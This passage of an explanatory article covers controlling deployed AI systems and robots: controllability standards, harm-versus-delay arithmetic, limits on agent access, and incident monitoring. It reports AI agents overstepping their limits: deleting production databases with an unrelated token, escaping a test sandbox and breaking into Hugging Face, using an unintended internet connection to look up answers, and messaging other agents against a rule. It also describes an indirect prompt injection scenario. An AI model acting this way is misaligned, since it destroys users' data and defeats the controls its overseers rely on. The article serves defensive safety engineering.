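# Controlling AI systems and robots after deployment and limiting the harm of accidents

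## What it means for a deployed system to be controllable

Controlling deployed AI systems means intervening in an AI system or robot that is already in use, and limiting the harm once it has gone wrong. The field covers industrial and humanoid robots, driverless vehicles and software agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases, e-mail or a command line. All of these systems act without a person checking each step, so a fault can do damage for some time before anyone intervenes.

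The work roughly follows the order of an accident. Engineers first limit what the system can reach. If it goes wrong, a person or a monitoring program detects the problem, and a person takes over or stops the system. People then undo what they can, organise the response, report to the authorities where the law requires it, and look for the cause so they can fix it.

The developer that builds a model or machine is often a different company from the deployer that puts it to use and runs it. An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or comes close to it, and an accident is an incident that nobody intended. A delivery robot's breakdown in traffic is an accident. A fraudster tricking a customer-service chatbot into promising refunds is an incident but not an accident, because the fraudster intended it. Official definitions vary. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach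 Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), uses "AI incident" only for unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate.

### The ISO/IEC definition

Whether people can act during an incident depends on the system's controllability. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give a general definition in their technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024): controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how it works. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a separate monitoring program can qualify.

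The word "external" in this definition means that an AI system does not control itself. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that does the controlling. Training a model to halt when it meets trouble may well make it safer, but does not make it controllable in this sense, because the training gives nobody outside the system a way to intervene.

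To be controllable, a deployed system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. For example, *'It's kind of adorable'*, a Caplin News report on pavement delivery robots in South Florida, describes how a robot sends a call for help and a remote operator looks through its cameras and guides it on its way. The camera picture shows the operator the robot's state, and the steering commands are the instructions it carries out.

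The specification's other terms also apply to this robot. A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply an intervention, such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. The robot's receiver for steering commands is a control point. A transfer of control is a change from one controller to another, here from the navigation software to the remote operator. The transfer alone does not change the robot's motion, so even a brief delay before the operator uses the controls matters in a fast-moving accident.

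A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe. ISO/IEC also classify uncertain states as unsafe, so a robot counts as unsafe while its condition is unknown. Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. For example, a robot standing still is in a safe state on a wide pavement but not on a railway line.

The second case happened in Miami on the evening of 15 January 2026, when a robot belonging to the company Coco stopped on railway tracks. A man who filmed it estimated that it had been there for about 15 minutes when a train crushed it (FOX 26 Houston, *Caught on camera*, 2026). NDTV reported his account that a delivery worker had already phoned the company to say where the robot was. Human safety pilots monitor these robots, according to OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction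 in Miami* (2026). Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure", and the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) records no injuries.

The specification calls this condition an out of control state, which it defines as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. It lists interrupted communication, defects, shortage of resources and security problems among the causes. A motionless machine can also be out of control. Even if the Miami robot's cameras and radio still worked, no command could move it off the tracks.

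### Other meanings of the word

Documents on AI and vehicle safety use "controllability" to mean several different things, so a claim that a product is controllable means little unless the reader knows which meaning is intended.

Japan's AI Safety Institute defines controllability as the degree to which people can minimise the impact of an AI system's autonomous behaviour, given the situation. By this definition, a system is more controllable when people can intervene more precisely. An agent that shows its operators what it is doing and has a single master switch meets both of the ISO/IEC conditions, but it does poorly on the Institute's scale because the only available intervention halts the healthy work along with the faulty part. The Institute would rather see operators cut off one outside service, or swap one model for another, while the rest keeps running. ISO/IEC also makes showing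 the system's state one of its two conditions for controllability, whereas the Institute treats it as a separate quality, observability.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability differently, as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside support. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, notes that these people can include passengers and anyone near the vehicle. In practice, the driver's reaction is usually the one that matters. The standard sorts hazards into four classes of controllability. It combines a hazard's class with the severity of the possible injury and the share of driving time in which the situation arises to set a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest.

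| Class | Name in ISO 26262 | Share of people who could usually avoid the harm | Level for a common, life-threatening hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | no figure | not in the lookup table |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more (inferred) | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | under 90% (inferred) | D |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes only the 90% figure for C2, which comes from an informative, non-binding annex to the 2011 edition. It also cites the rule that neighbouring classes differ by an order of magnitude, so if at most 10% of people fail to avoid the harm in C2, at most 1% fail in C1. C3 covers anything below 90%. Even the quoted figure is open to interpretation, because the annex does not specify which drivers make up the 90% or how often "usually" is.

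So the rating rests on expert judgement, which is hard to reproduce. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 hazard assessments of unintended drive force from industrial car projects and asked nine language models to reproduce the experts' ratings. The best score for controllability was 0.216, on a measure where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally, however rare. *SAFARI* identifies misjudged controllability as one of the two main sources of error.

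A system can be controllable under one of these definitions but not another. Passengers in a driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals, for example, cannot correct a fault. In a study of automated lane centring, the US road-safety agency NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for vehicles at automation Levels 4 and 5, which need no human driver, so it put them all in C3, the worst class. But a car like this is controllable under TS 8200 if control-room staff can see where it is and what it is doing, and can order it to stop.

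The reverse can also happen. Suppose a pavement robot loses its radio link and keeps rolling at walking pace towards a crowd. It is out of control because no instruction reaches it. But nearly everyone in its path can step aside, so an engineer who applied the car scale by analogy (the standard is for road vehicles) might reasonably choose C1.

Without a driver, a car loses one of the three reasons for lowering a component's integrity level, but the other two, mild injury and rare situations, still apply. In the lookup table that NHTSA reproduces, a C3 hazard that can cause only the mildest class of injury reaches level B at most, and in rare situations it needs no integrity level. Electronic Design therefore goes too far when it concludes that every safety-related component of a driverless car needs level D because controllability falls close to zero.

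In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the car standard's logic but replacing its measure of the chance that a driver avoids harm. They would instead measure the chance that the vehicle switches to a backup system and reaches a safe state within the time the fault allows. They call this transferability and grade it from T0, a seamless switch, to T3, where no usable backup exists. They also separate the grade that the design promises from the grade that tests support in a given setting. A car designed to pull over reliably might have a design grade of T1, but on a road with a blocked shoulder it may only be able to stop in its lane, which is closer to T2. The developer would then have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the car off such roads. They acknowledge that the thresholds between the grades are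 not yet settled, and they offer the proposal as a supplement for standards bodies to consider.

For remote driving, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) defines loss of controllability as the point when nobody can any longer interact with the vehicle to bring it to a desired location. A car that still responds to "stop" but no longer responds to "drive on" has therefore lost controllability. Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, the same car keeps some controllability but has fewer control points. From here on, "controllability" has the ISO/IEC meaning unless otherwise stated.

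### Seeing and intervening: four combinations

The Institute's distinction between observability and controllability is useful in practice because either can fail without the other. It defines observability as the extent to which people can monitor, in real time, the basis for an AI system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow. A system can therefore have both properties, only observability, only controllability, or neither.

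The AI Safety Institute calls a situation unmanaged when the system is neither observable nor controllable, and illustrates this with an invented factory. An agent there reads outside reports as it plans production and arranges shipments. One report contains hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection), and the agent orders an unauthorised shipment in the middle of the night. By the time the staff notice, the goods have gone. The developer says the model is normal, the firm that supplied the agent cites an unexpected command, and nobody has the records to establish what went wrong.

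A system is *observable but not controllable* when people can see the anomaly but cannot intervene. This was true of the Miami robot, at least in its last minutes. A bystander was filming it and the company had reportedly received a call, but the robot stayed where it was.

A system can be *controllable but not observable*. Its operators can stop it but cannot tell what is wrong with it, so they stop too much. The Institute's fictional call centre comes close to this case. Its chatbot begins telling every caller that returns are free, because an attacker has altered one of the documents it consults. The company finds no trace of the cause and suspends its use of AI altogether. The Institute classifies this example as "unmanaged", presumably because the returns had swamped the warehouse before anyone acted, but the ending shows that switching a system off without a diagnosis ends the useful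 service along with the harm.

In the better version of the factory story, the system is both observable and controllable. Monitoring software finds the abnormal command in the report, and a policy engine (a program that enforces preset rules) blocks that one shipment while the other work continues.

These stories illustrate what the Institute hopes for, and it offers no measurements of how often real systems reach the last situation. But they show why its advice on containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone knows the cause, starts with being able to see the smallest part that needs stopping.

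### Reliability and human oversight

Reliability is how often a system fails to do what it should, while controllability is what people can do when it fails. According to Electronic Design, the older industrial safety standard IEC 61508 limits software at one of its stricter levels to one dangerous failure in ten million hours. This is purely a reliability target, since a component could meet it and still leave people unable to do anything when it fails. A delivery robot that gets stuck twice a day is unreliable, but it is quite controllable if it calls for help each time and follows the operator's steering.

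Controllability and reliability affect each other. ISO/IEC expect controllability to improve a system's overall reliability, and consider it important for AI techniques that cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour. This includes most current AI models, whose developers cannot prove in advance how they will act. Being able to intervene matters more when there is less assurance that a system will behave as intended. But when a system rarely fails, its operators get little practice at intervening.

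Human oversight is something people do, whereas controllability is a property of the machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the humans responsible for operations can interpret it and intervene. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite for oversight. A control point does nothing until somebody uses it, so oversight also needs a person who is watching, understands what the screen shows, and has the authority to act. In Miami, the arrangement included safety pilots, but the machine could not respond. In the factory story, a working stop button would not have helped if everyone had gone home.

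*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a problem that a switch can't solve. Developers design AI to require as little as possible from the people who benefit from it, but those people often have to step in when it goes wrong, and by then they are out of practice at the task. The paper argues that existing descriptions of controllability give designers too little guidance on this problem. It treats the ability to intervene in an otherwise automatic process as a variant of controllability that needs its own design rules.

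### How delay turns into harm

What any of this is worth in an accident depends largely on time. A simple formula, which comes from none of the standards above, makes the dependence visible:

**H = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act) + harm that continues afterwards**

H is the total harm, and r is the harm done per second while the fault lasts. The time to notice runs from the first wrong action until a controller becomes aware of it, and depends on how well the system shows its state. The time to decide depends on the controller. The time to act runs from the decision until the system has carried out the instruction, and depends on the system's control points. The last term is the harm from whatever the intervention does not reach.

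Harm here includes lost money and damaged property. The ISO 26262 definition, quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), covers only physical injury or damage to persons, so it would exclude a wrong payment or the wreck of the Miami robot.

Suppose an agent in an accounts department starts making two wrong $50 payments every second, so r is $100 per second. Assume nothing continues after the stop. The staff need 600 seconds to notice, 45 to decide and 15 to act.

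| Case | Notice (s) | Decide (s) | Act (s) | Total (s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 45 | 15 | 660 | $66,000 |
| Notice after one minute | 60 | 45 | 15 | 120 | $12,000 |
| Halve the time to act | 600 | 45 | 7.5 | 652.5 | $65,250 |

Each second of delay in this example costs $100, and nearly all the delay comes before anyone knows there is a problem. Noticing the problem after one minute saves $54,000, while halving the time to act saves only $750. A faster stop button is therefore a poor purchase for this deployer, at least at first. Once the alarm comes after a minute, the remaining loss is $12,000, of which $4,500 comes from the 45 seconds spent deciding what to do. At that point, a rule that lets the person on duty stop the agent without asking a manager starts to look worthwhile.

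The final term can offset some of the benefit of a quick stop. If 40 payments are already queued at the bank when the agent stops, and nobody can cancel them, they add $2,000 to the loss however quickly it stopped.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which understates the loss from a slow response if the agent's error spreads. Suppose the loss per second starts at $100 and doubles every minute. A 120-second response then costs about $26,000 instead of $12,000, and a 660-second response costs about $17.7 million instead of $66,000. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that noticing a fault early matters much more when the fault can spread.

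Some accidents do all their harm at once, so a rate of harm per second doesn't describe them usefully. In Miami, the robot was on the tracks for about 15 minutes before any harm occurred. Preventing the harm depended on noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting within that time. Because the robot couldn't move, a person would have had to get to the crossing and drag it clear, so a faster alarm could have helped only by sending someone sooner.

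## Limiting what a system can reach before anything goes wrong

Software agents often leave people no time to act, whereas people in Miami had at least some. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady pace, a developer who noticed after one minute and immediately stopped it would still have lost about 28,000 of them. When an accident is over before anyone can notice it, the harm depends only on what the agent could reach and how fast it could act, so the deployer has to set both beforehand.

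Engineers limit a system's reach mainly in five ways. Least privilege gives an agent only the access its task requires. Separate environments keep test work away from the live system, called production. Isolated execution runs the agent in a closed-off space, or sandbox. Caps restrict how much the agent can spend or change in a given time. Gradual release exposes a small share of users to a new system first.

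A limit here means a restriction that other software enforces whatever the model does, so instructions in a prompt don't count. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 56 in which the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from because the software had condensed a long session.

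### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the service. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a mismatch between credentials, the keys, passwords or tokens that give a program access to another system. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, although nobody had asked for a deletion. It searched for a credential, found a token in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume, including the live database,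 in nine seconds.

The founder and the hosting company both describe the credential as a Railway token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly calls the token a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud.

Crane and Railway differ on whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says a project token can be tied to one environment. The token in this case had account-wide access, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to have been mistaken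 about environments, but none of the three token types, as Railway describes them, is restricted to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

There was also confusion about the backups. In the first statement, a day after the deletion, Crane wrote that they had been lost with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. The company restored that copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a count of cases by the security vendor Cyera, still describes some data as permanently lost.

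Later statements from both sides superseded that version. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, that the company also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports that both chief executives said the restoration took 30 minutes, counted from when the two men made direct contact. By the time they did, PocketOS had been without its recent data for more than 30 hours.

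None of the five limits would have prevented the agent from forming a bad plan, but several could have stopped the plan from working.

| Step | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Isolated execution: only the task's own files are visible |
| The command left the developer's machine for Railway | Isolated execution: the network allows only addresses the task needs |
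| Railway accepted a domain token for a deletion | Least privilege: a token valid only for domain changes |
| Staging work reached the live database | Separate environments: a token valid only in staging, and no shared volumes |
| The deletion took effect at once | A delay before deletion becomes final |

Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the delay there. Crane also complained that the interface had no rate limit, but a limit would not have helped, because one command was enough to cause the deletion.

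### Least privilege

Least privilege blocks actions that have nothing to do with the task, whether the cause is a model's error or an attacker's instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) splits it into several levels. For an agent that handles refunds, the deployer decides which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the refund tool, which customer can be refunded and for what amount, how much of the customer's record the model receives, and how much of this authority the agent can pass to another agent.

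Each level can also block something legitimate. The same paper recommends that designers measure false denials, the burden on users and added delay, as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for measuring these.

In practice, deployers rarely get close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. Much of this excess persists because the people who hold it never use it, but agents are less predictable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that mainstream agents commonly pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They did so more often after a temporary tool failure, and instructions in the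 prompt then helped only a little. The PocketOS agent also sought wider access after a failure.

Least privilege also fails when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action. For example, an agent with permission to edit a file can still ruin it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a measurement in which an agent took unrequested but permitted actions at rates from 0.0% to 17.1%, depending only on how the prompt was worded.

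### Separate test and production systems

If development and production use separate databases, a mistake during development damages only test data. The best evidence for this comes from a reconstruction of a July 2025 accident, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recreated the situation offline. An agent had to repair a search function, and the project's test routine rebuilt a table in the same database that the live site used. Running the tests, which any careful programmer would do, wiped 1,206 production records. In an otherwise identical copy, the tests used a temporary database and so could not wipe production records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions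 with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one.

A staging environment is a second system to pay for and keep up to date. Test data is also less messy than real data, so some faults appear only after release. The separation also depends on keeping production credentials away from the agent. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent could reach a file containing a token that gave access to production.

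### Isolated execution

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses a command can access. It is stronger than a filter that looks for dangerous words in the command, because different commands can have the same effect. If a filter blocks the usual delete command, an agent can still delete the file with a line of Python. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, general commands bypassed the rules that governed the agent's built-in file tools.

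Among the reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved damage outside the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. A well-fitted sandbox could address these cases, but it would not protect files inside the folder, because the agent needs to be able to change them.

Sandboxes also interfered with work by blocking test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that users switch the sandbox off after enough of these offers.

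Even specialists leave gaps in sandboxes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how OpenAI models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave a test sandbox in July 2026 and break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because its sandbox had an unintended internet connection, which it used to look up the answers.

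Wang and colleagues rebuilt an early step of the OpenAI case, in which agents with impossible tasks began coordinating on a message board. Listing a shared board in the agents' configuration was enough to start the coordination. When the researchers added a prompt rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key for their task posted anyway. When the configuration listed a read-only copy instead, none of 70 did. Removing the shared service is evidently safer than telling agents not to use it.

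### Caps on spending and on actions per minute

A cap does not prevent an error, but it keeps the error small until somebody notices. If every change is wrong and the agent stops as soon as people detect the fault, the earlier formula for harm reduces to:

**records damaged = changes per minute × minutes to detection**

An agent limited to 20 record changes a minute can damage up to 200 records if its errors take 10 minutes to detect. Without the limit, an agent making 50 changes a second can damage 30,000 in the same time.

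A deployer can also use the formula to work out the cap from the number of records its staff could repair by hand. If they could repair 50 and a fault takes ten minutes to detect, the cap should be five changes a minute. Alternatively, the agent could stop after 50 changes until someone has reviewed them, which limits unreviewed changes to 50 even if nobody notices the fault.

The cap slows legitimate work just as much. A legitimate update of 30,000 records takes 10 minutes without the cap and 25 hours with it. The cap must also count records rather than commands, because one command can alter a whole table. In the example, ten agents can together damage 2,000 records if each has its own cap instead of sharing one. However low it is set, a rate cap can't help when a single action does all the harm, as happened at PocketOS.

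Spending caps are simpler, because spending is already measured as a number. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours with nothing to stop it. At that pace, a $200 limit would have halted it after about nine minutes. They also list three bills of $47,000 each from agents stuck in loops, though because the sums are identical, some of these may be the same event reported more than once. A spending cap can also halt a useful job halfway, and the unfinished work may cause problems of its own.

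### Release to a small share of users first

Suppose a deployer with 10,000 users gives a new agent to 1% of them. A fault that affects everyone who uses the agent would then harm 100 people instead of 10,000. However, a fault that affects one user in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of appearing among those first 100. If it doesn't appear, the full release will harm about ten people. Gradual release also delays the benefits for the other users and requires the deployer to run two versions at once.

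A staged rollout also fails when the stages move faster than people can notice trouble. On Railway's blog, Brody Over gives the timeline of an update to the company's automated abuse detection, which acts on customers' systems without asking, though it is not an AI agent. Engineers did a dry run at 12:35 and began a staged live release at 14:33. By 14:47 they noticed that it was shutting down customers' services, and at 14:56 they reverted it. Recovery finished at 18:31. If stages advance automatically, each one needs to last longer than it usually takes to detect a problem, so that engineers can stop the release before it reaches everyone.

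Researchers have paid little attention to this limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering and found seven on deployment, a category that includes staged release. Only one reported direct experience from a deployed system.

### How often excessive access is the cause

Company surveys give little evidence of how often excessive access causes incidents. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) cites a report by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, that found 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour, including unauthorised access. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected agent security incident within a year. Neither figure isolates excessive access as a cause, and the second includes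 organisations that only suspected an incident.

Cyera's count is more specific. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from incident databases, research, the security press and online forums, sorted them with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They classified 59 incidents as poor access control, but that category also includes agents that bypassed working safeguards. Their three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, so 59 out of 188 is not a reliable share.

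Wang and colleagues offer the best independent figures. Their software searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each against the most detailed source available. Of 253 incidents, they kept 199 in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Two language models assigned each a root cause, a third settled disagreements, and one of the researchers agreed with all 30 labels in a random sample.

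Of the 199 cases, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, and 72 involved real-world harm. There was no attacker in 62 of those 72. The most common root cause among the 72 was a wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 cases), followed by unchecked authority (21 cases, or 29%). Unchecked authority covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope.

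That 29% probably understates how often tighter access would have helped, because each case gets only one label. An agent that deletes the wrong database, for example, also had permission to delete it. Adding the wrong-target errors brings the total to 44 of 72 cases, or 61%, though some of those errors involved access that the task needed.

Neither percentage is a failure rate, because public collections miss whatever companies keep quiet and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own 487 records, which include 92 failures without an adversary. It leaves tool privileges out of its analysis because too few sources record them.

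### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

People use agents because agents can work out for themselves how to do a task, and every limit rules out some ways of doing it. A developer who must foresee every file and command an agent will need might as well write an ordinary program. Users act as if they believe this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's finding that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, which makes human approval of individual actions look like a formality. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who switched approvals off because the interruptions slowed them down, on machines with credentials for production systems. Two of their agents deleted production tables, but the company lost nothing because these happened to be scratch tables that the developers meant to rebuild.

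The usual approach is to start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence accumulates. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way. Users grant an agent access as it turns out to need it, and the agent's changes stay provisional until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, this tighter control matched the ordinary setup's 99% success rate and interrupted users less often.

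It takes many sessions without harm to show that harm is rare. By the calculation that Wang and colleagues use, 15 harmless sessions are compatible with a true harm rate as high as about 20%, and 30 with a rate as high as about 11%. To lower that upper bound to 1%, a deployer needs roughly 300 such sessions (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). The sessions must also resemble the system's future work, and they are weaker evidence about a new model version, since the models in the replications differed widely in how often they caused harm.

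The reply seems right for access that the work requires. A refund agent with a long clean record at a $50 limit can reasonably be given a $100 limit. But much of the excess access in these cases served no task. PocketOS, for example, would have lost no useful autonomy if its domain token had been unable to delete a database.

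## Noticing that a deployed system is going wrong

Limits reduce the harm a system can do per minute, but the total harm still depends on how long it takes anyone to notice the problem. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 hidden faults from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant agent. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu found that noticing such a fault takes 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

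### Why AI failures are harder to notice than a crash

A program that crashes usually leaves an error message. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that run language models, calls such failures loud because ordinary monitoring picks them up. In a silent failure, the service returns its normal success code and passes every health check, but the content is wrong. For example, the service may have dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model.

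A language model can also turn an error into convincing text. One of Wu's nightly jobs collected ideas from about 290 notes and had a model summarise them. A malformed character made the requests fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the ideas should have been. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The system sent it to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test still passed.

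Behaviour also varies between runs. Microsoft points out in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. An engineer who reruns the prompt from a user's complaint and gets a good answer has therefore learned little. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, there is still a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 attempts.

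The cause may also lie in the data or in somebody else's service. The AI Safety Institute notes that staff often first detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and connect it to the AI only when they analyse the cause. In Wu's system, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The free quota at the backup model provider had run out, and the provider's response included that reason. Three programs then passed the error along, each dropping some of the detail, until the alert contained nothing a person could act on.

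### Signals a deployer can watch

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is running. A watchdog timer raises an alarm, or restarts the program, when the signal stops arriving. Together they catch crashes, freezes and lost connections, whatever the program's task. Because they check only whether the signal arrives, they miss a program that is running normally but doing the wrong thing, as the PocketOS agent was when it deleted the database.

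Wu describes a case in which an agent saved notes in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for its heartbeat instructions. The software then had the model answer every message with a bare acknowledgement, and it removed these acknowledgements before delivery. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although each component was working as designed.

Watchdogs can fail too, and one of Wu's stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. During a nine-hour outage, three separate alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours setting had muted it. Wu now has an independent job check the watchdog, and sends alerts about a failed component by a route that does not depend on that component. Wu also tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch. One of these tests revealed that 67 older checks had been running empty commands and passing for months.

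Action logs record the commands an agent runs, the tools it calls and the files it changes. A program that compares each entry with what the task should involve can catch a deletion in the middle of a routine job. It will probably miss a refund of a normal amount to the wrong customer, because that entry looks like the others. The program will also be too late to stop an accident that takes nine seconds, unless it can hold the action until the check is done.

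An empty log can be misleading too. The longest fault Wu describes, a backup that failed for 60 days, lasted partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal.

Monitoring error rates catches outages, overloads and expired passwords. A typical monitor at Microsoft raises an alarm if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, but it counts only the failures that software recognises. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors of generative-AI services also gave more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%).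 Some of this gap reflects how new these services were, since nearly half were still in development or preview. The figures also predate most of today's agents.

Deployers can also score output quality, but a score can hold steady while something else gets worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways agents fail in production. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

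A check for unusual inputs compares incoming requests with those the system was built and tested for. It can give a warning before the system produces any output, and it is useful for detecting malformed data, unfamiliar languages and some attacks. In the case of the invented crisis, checking the summarising model's inputs could have caught the error messages. But the check misses faults in the system itself, which can cause bad answers to ordinary requests, and it also flags many unusual inputs that are harmless.

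Users and bystanders notice things that nobody thought to measure. A person reading the output found roughly 70% of the faults in Wu's collection, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. The collection leaves out faults that the tests caught, so this figure doesn't measure how useful the tests were. The collection also covers only one system and can't include faults that nobody has noticed.

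Reports from people usually arrive after the harm has begun, and users can report only what they see. A customer quoted the wrong price, for example, may never find out. A report also has to reach somebody who can act on it. In Miami, a delivery worker reportedly phoned the company before the train came.

### Fast detection and false alarms

A monitor that reacts to every small rise in failures will often react to bad luck. If it waits for more evidence, a real fault does more harm in the meantime. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, makes this trade explicit. Researchers use the version for yes/no outcomes to monitor surgeons' results, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes. The test keeps a running score, S, and updates it after each case:

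**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of the new case)**

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the new outcome fits a raised failure rate than the normal one. Suppose a system normally fails in 1% of cases and the deployer wants to detect a rise to 3%:

- A failure adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099.
- A success adds ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204.

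About 54 successes cancel one failure. The score never drops below zero, so a long run of successes can't offset later failures and delay an alarm. With h = 5, five failures in quick succession set off the alarm, but four do not.

At a 3% failure rate the score rises by an average of 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.01316 per case, before counting the floor at zero. At 1% it falls by an average of 0.00922. Wald's approximation, a standard shortcut for tests of this kind, then gives:

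- **Cases from the rise to the alarm:** (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / 0.01316 = 4.007 / 0.01316 ≈ 304
- **Cases between false alarms:** (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.00922 = 142.4 / 0.00922 ≈ 15,450

A system that handles 10,000 cases an hour gets through 167 a minute. It would detect the rise in about 1.8 minutes, after about nine failures. But it would also give a false alarm every 93 minutes, or 15 to 16 times a day, and the staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. A higher threshold solves most of this problem at little cost:

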